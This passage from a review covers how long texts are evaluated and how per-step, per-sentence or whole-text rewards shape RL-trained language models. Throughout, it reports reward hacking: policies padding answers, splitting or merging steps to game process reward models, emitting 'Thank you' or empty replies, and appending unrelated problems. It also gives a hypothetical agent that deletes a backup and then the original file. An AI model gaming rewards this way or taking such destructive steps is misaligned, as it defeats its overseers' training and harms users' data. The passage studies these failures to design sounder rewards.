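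Chang and colleagues developed an automatic score from this work, the share of sentences without such errors. It didn't correlate with people's highly subjective preferences between whole summaries. One way of generating summaries produced more errors but also more detail, and annotators sometimes preferred the detail.

Checking each claim in a summary does not reveal what the summary leaves out. To find such omissions for *FABLES* (2024), researchers hired people who had already read the books for pleasure. These readers checked 3,158 claims in summaries of 26 books and commented on each summary as a whole. The researchers used the comments to classify omissions and found that all the models often left out key events, details and themes.

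Machine-written stories also contradict themselves. *Lost in Stories* (Li, Guo and colleagues, 2026) introduced a checker that quotes the evidence for each contradiction. Most contradictions concerned facts or time, and they tended to appear around the middle of the story.

Dividing the number of errors by the length of the text can hide such problems. *ConWriter* (2026) points out that a longer story can dilute a small number of detected contradictions. For example, two contradictions give a rate of 1 per 1,000 words in a 2,000-word story, but only 0.2 per 1,000 words in a 10,000-word story. A contradiction such as a dead character coming back to life bothers a reader who notices it just as much in the longer story.

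### Why adding up rewards can favour padding

Local rewards can also encourage a policy to write a worse text. Under the weights Wu and colleagues used, a true but irrelevant one-clause sentence earns 0.5 for accuracy and loses 0.3 for relevance, a net gain of 0.2 before the drift penalty. Adding five such sentences about the Apollo missions to the Moon answer would earn 1 point, as much as correcting the false figure of 35 days.

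| Relevance weight | Gain from a true, irrelevant sentence | Gain from a true, relevant sentence | Average answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 75 |
| 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 110 |

Answers got longer as padding received more reward, even though relevant sentences received less. This fits the calculation, but some of the extra text may have been useful background rather than padding.

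The real incentive to pad may be stronger, because the relevance model made many mistakes. If it misses 30% of irrelevant clauses, the average gain at a weight of 0.3 rises from 0.2 to 0.38. But an irrelevant sentence with two clauses loses 0.1, so padding raises the reward only when the sentences are short. In the experiment, the policy didn't pad much. Its answers to a separate set of questions averaged 102 in length, versus 97 for the starting model.

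### How models have exploited step rewards

In mathematics, policies have exploited step rewards far more. In *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024) trained a small Qwen model with a reward for the correct answer plus a PRM's score for every step. The model learned to write many short steps that did nothing to solve the problem. In one solution, "Understand pattern" scored 0.98, and later steps consisted of a single word or an emoji. Even the step "nothing" scored 0.13, so adding it still raised the total reward. That total was 146.42, although a correct answer was worth only 1. The model solved fewer problems than one trained on final answers alone.

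Simple corrections for length didn't stop padding from raising a solution's reward. Gao and colleagues took correct solutions and repeated parts of them or added nonsense. When the last sentence was repeated enough times, the padded solution got a higher reward than the original, both with a length penalty and when the reward was divided by length.

*ScalePRM* reports other exploits. When 40% of the reward came from the share of correct steps, the policy split simple arithmetic into smaller steps, and one solution grew from 19 steps to 39. Splitting raises this share when a solution contains an error, because one wrong step leaves 94.7% of steps correct in a 19-step solution and 97.4% in a 39-step one. Under another formula, which divided each step's reward by the number of steps, the policy put its whole solution into a single step.

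Human labels don't prevent this. In *Stop Summation*, Cheng, Qiao and colleagues (2025) trained a PRM on the human labels in PRM800K. When they then trained a policy on the sum of the PRM's step scores, training collapsed after 25 updates. The policy had learned to write introductory thinking steps, which scored well, without going on to solve the problem.

They then based the reward on the lowest step score instead of the sum. The policy did about as well as one trained on final answers, and reached the same accuracy with about 30% as many updates. But after 270 updates it began to write "Thank you", "Happy Birthday" or nothing. The PRM scores each step without using the steps that come after it, so it gave these replies high scores even though no solution followed.

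| How the step scores are combined | Exploit |
|---|---|
| Added up | Write more steps |
| Averaged | Split easy steps into smaller ones |
| Each divided by the number of steps | Put everything in one step |
| Lowest score counts | Write something harmless and stop |

Critic models can exploit local rewards too. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) describes a model rewarded for writing critiques similar to people's. When the reward measured how many of the points in the human critiques it covered, the model wrote far too many critiques. Under a stricter measure, it eventually repeated identical ones. Its reward for the critiques kept rising while its reward for correct verdicts fell.

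### Actions that pay off later

When raters judge behaviour one step at a time, a good move can look like a mistake. In the Mountain Car task, a rater who scores each push by whether it brings the car closer to the goal would penalise reversing to build up speed. Judging short clips has the same weakness if the clips end before the benefit of a move appears.

A harmful plan can also consist of actions that each look harmless. Suppose an agent deletes a backup because the original file still exists, and an hour later deletes the original because the records still list a backup. Each action seems reasonable given its stated reason, but together they destroy the data.

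A rater who understands the task can approve of the reversing or object to the second deletion. This becomes harder with more actions, because the rater has to remember what the agent did earlier and predict what it will do next.

### Adding a reward for the whole text

The most direct remedy is to reward the whole output as well as its parts. Cheng and colleagues gave final-answer rewards on a tenth of the training problems and used the PRM on all of them. This kept training stable and prevented the collapse into empty replies. The policy averaged 53.3% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 49.3% for the PRM alone and 48.3% for final answers alone. Most of the lead came from one benchmark. On the other four, the combination averaged 46.0%, the PRM alone 45.4% and final answers alone 45.3%. The combination also came first with two other starting models.

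Essays and reports have no final answer to check, so the whole-text reward has to come from a judge. Ren and colleagues trained a reward model to prefer texts written from a full list of requirements to texts written after some requirements had been removed. The model therefore penalizes missing content without anyone marking it. A Qwen model trained with these rewards improved from 57.0 to 64.4 on a writing benchmark. On another benchmark, coherence improved for four of the five models they trained but fell from 94.4 to 92.7 for the fifth. The method covers only omissions that can be predicted from the request. If the user who asked about back pain hadn't mentioned dummy pills, an answer that left them out would break no requirement.

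The whole-text reward also has to be large enough to matter. Wu and colleagues used one for completeness, but a 1-point rise in the completeness score added only 0.3 to the total reward, less than two padding sentences would add. The local rewards grow with the length of the text, while the completeness reward is given only once.

Overall judgements also have weaknesses. Huang and colleagues found that language models often gave different long responses the same score when scoring them one at a time. Training algorithms that compare responses learn nothing from a group whose scores are all the same. Policies can also exploit overall judgements. In *ScalePRM*, before the researchers restricted the answer format, policies learned to append an unrelated problem that they could solve. The reward model approved the whole response, while accuracy on the real problems fell to almost zero.

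### Judging each part in context

A judge who sees the preceding text can penalize a section for repeating or contradicting it. Xu and colleagues rewarded reports section by section, and one of their three scores was for coherence with the earlier text. This score had no special effect on readability. Removing it lowered readability from 41.8 to 39.3, while removing the score for keeping to the section's title lowered it to 39.1 and removing the score for relevance lowered it to 37.8.

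Section rewards also produced more complete reports than a single reward for the document (34.0 against 31.9 for the smaller Qwen model). Although completeness is a property of the whole report, the policy wrote from an outline that already set out what to cover and in what order, so the sections were less likely to leave something out.

Without an outline, a judge who reads only up to the current section can't tell whether the policy will cover an important point later. The judge may also penalize the wrong passage. If page 2 gives the wrong age for a bridge and page 9 gives the right one, the judge takes points off page 9 because the contradiction first appears there.

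### Rewarding changes in the overall score

Another approach is to reward the change in the overall score after each part, as Wu and colleagues did for toxicity. The rewards add up to the total change, and a padding sentence that leaves the score unchanged gets no reward, however many times the policy repeats it. If the score of a chess player's position falls from 0.5 to 0.3 after a sacrifice and then rises to 0.8, the rewards are −0.2 and +0.5. The sacrifice therefore leads to a net reward of +0.3 if the learner counts later rewards.

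Gao and colleagues similarly used differences between the scores of neighbouring steps. They also tried subtracting a threshold from every score and capping the result at zero. With a threshold of 0.7, for example, a step that scores 0.98 gets a reward of 0 and one that scores 0.13 gets −0.57. Both methods stabilized training. However, the capped reward doesn't penalize a useless step that scores well, so training still needs the final-answer reward to push the policy towards solving the problem.

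Scoring each part by the difference it makes to the overall score misses anything the overall score misses. If the judge doesn't notice the missing comparison in the back pain answer, splitting its score among the five sentences won't reveal it. The judge also has to score unfinished work sensibly, which is difficult for a mystery novel that leaves questions open on purpose. A human rater would have to give ten scores instead of one for a ten-section report.

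### Labelling links between passages

Annotators can also label the relationship between two passages, as Chang and colleagues allowed. *Lost in Stories* uses a checker that pairs a contradiction with its evidence, and *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts* proposes a score that checks the order of events as well as the facts. A link between two passages identifies both places involved in a problem, but someone still has to decide which passage should lose the reward. These three projects used links to evaluate texts, not to train policies.

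Checking every pair of statements for a link quickly becomes impractical, since a text with 100 statements has 4,950 possible pairs and one with 200 has 19,900. People also disagree about which links a reader needs. Goyal and colleagues found that annotators differed on how much context an event or object required. Marking links between two passages also can't capture something the text never mentions, or an argument that fails only when a reader puts several paragraphs together.
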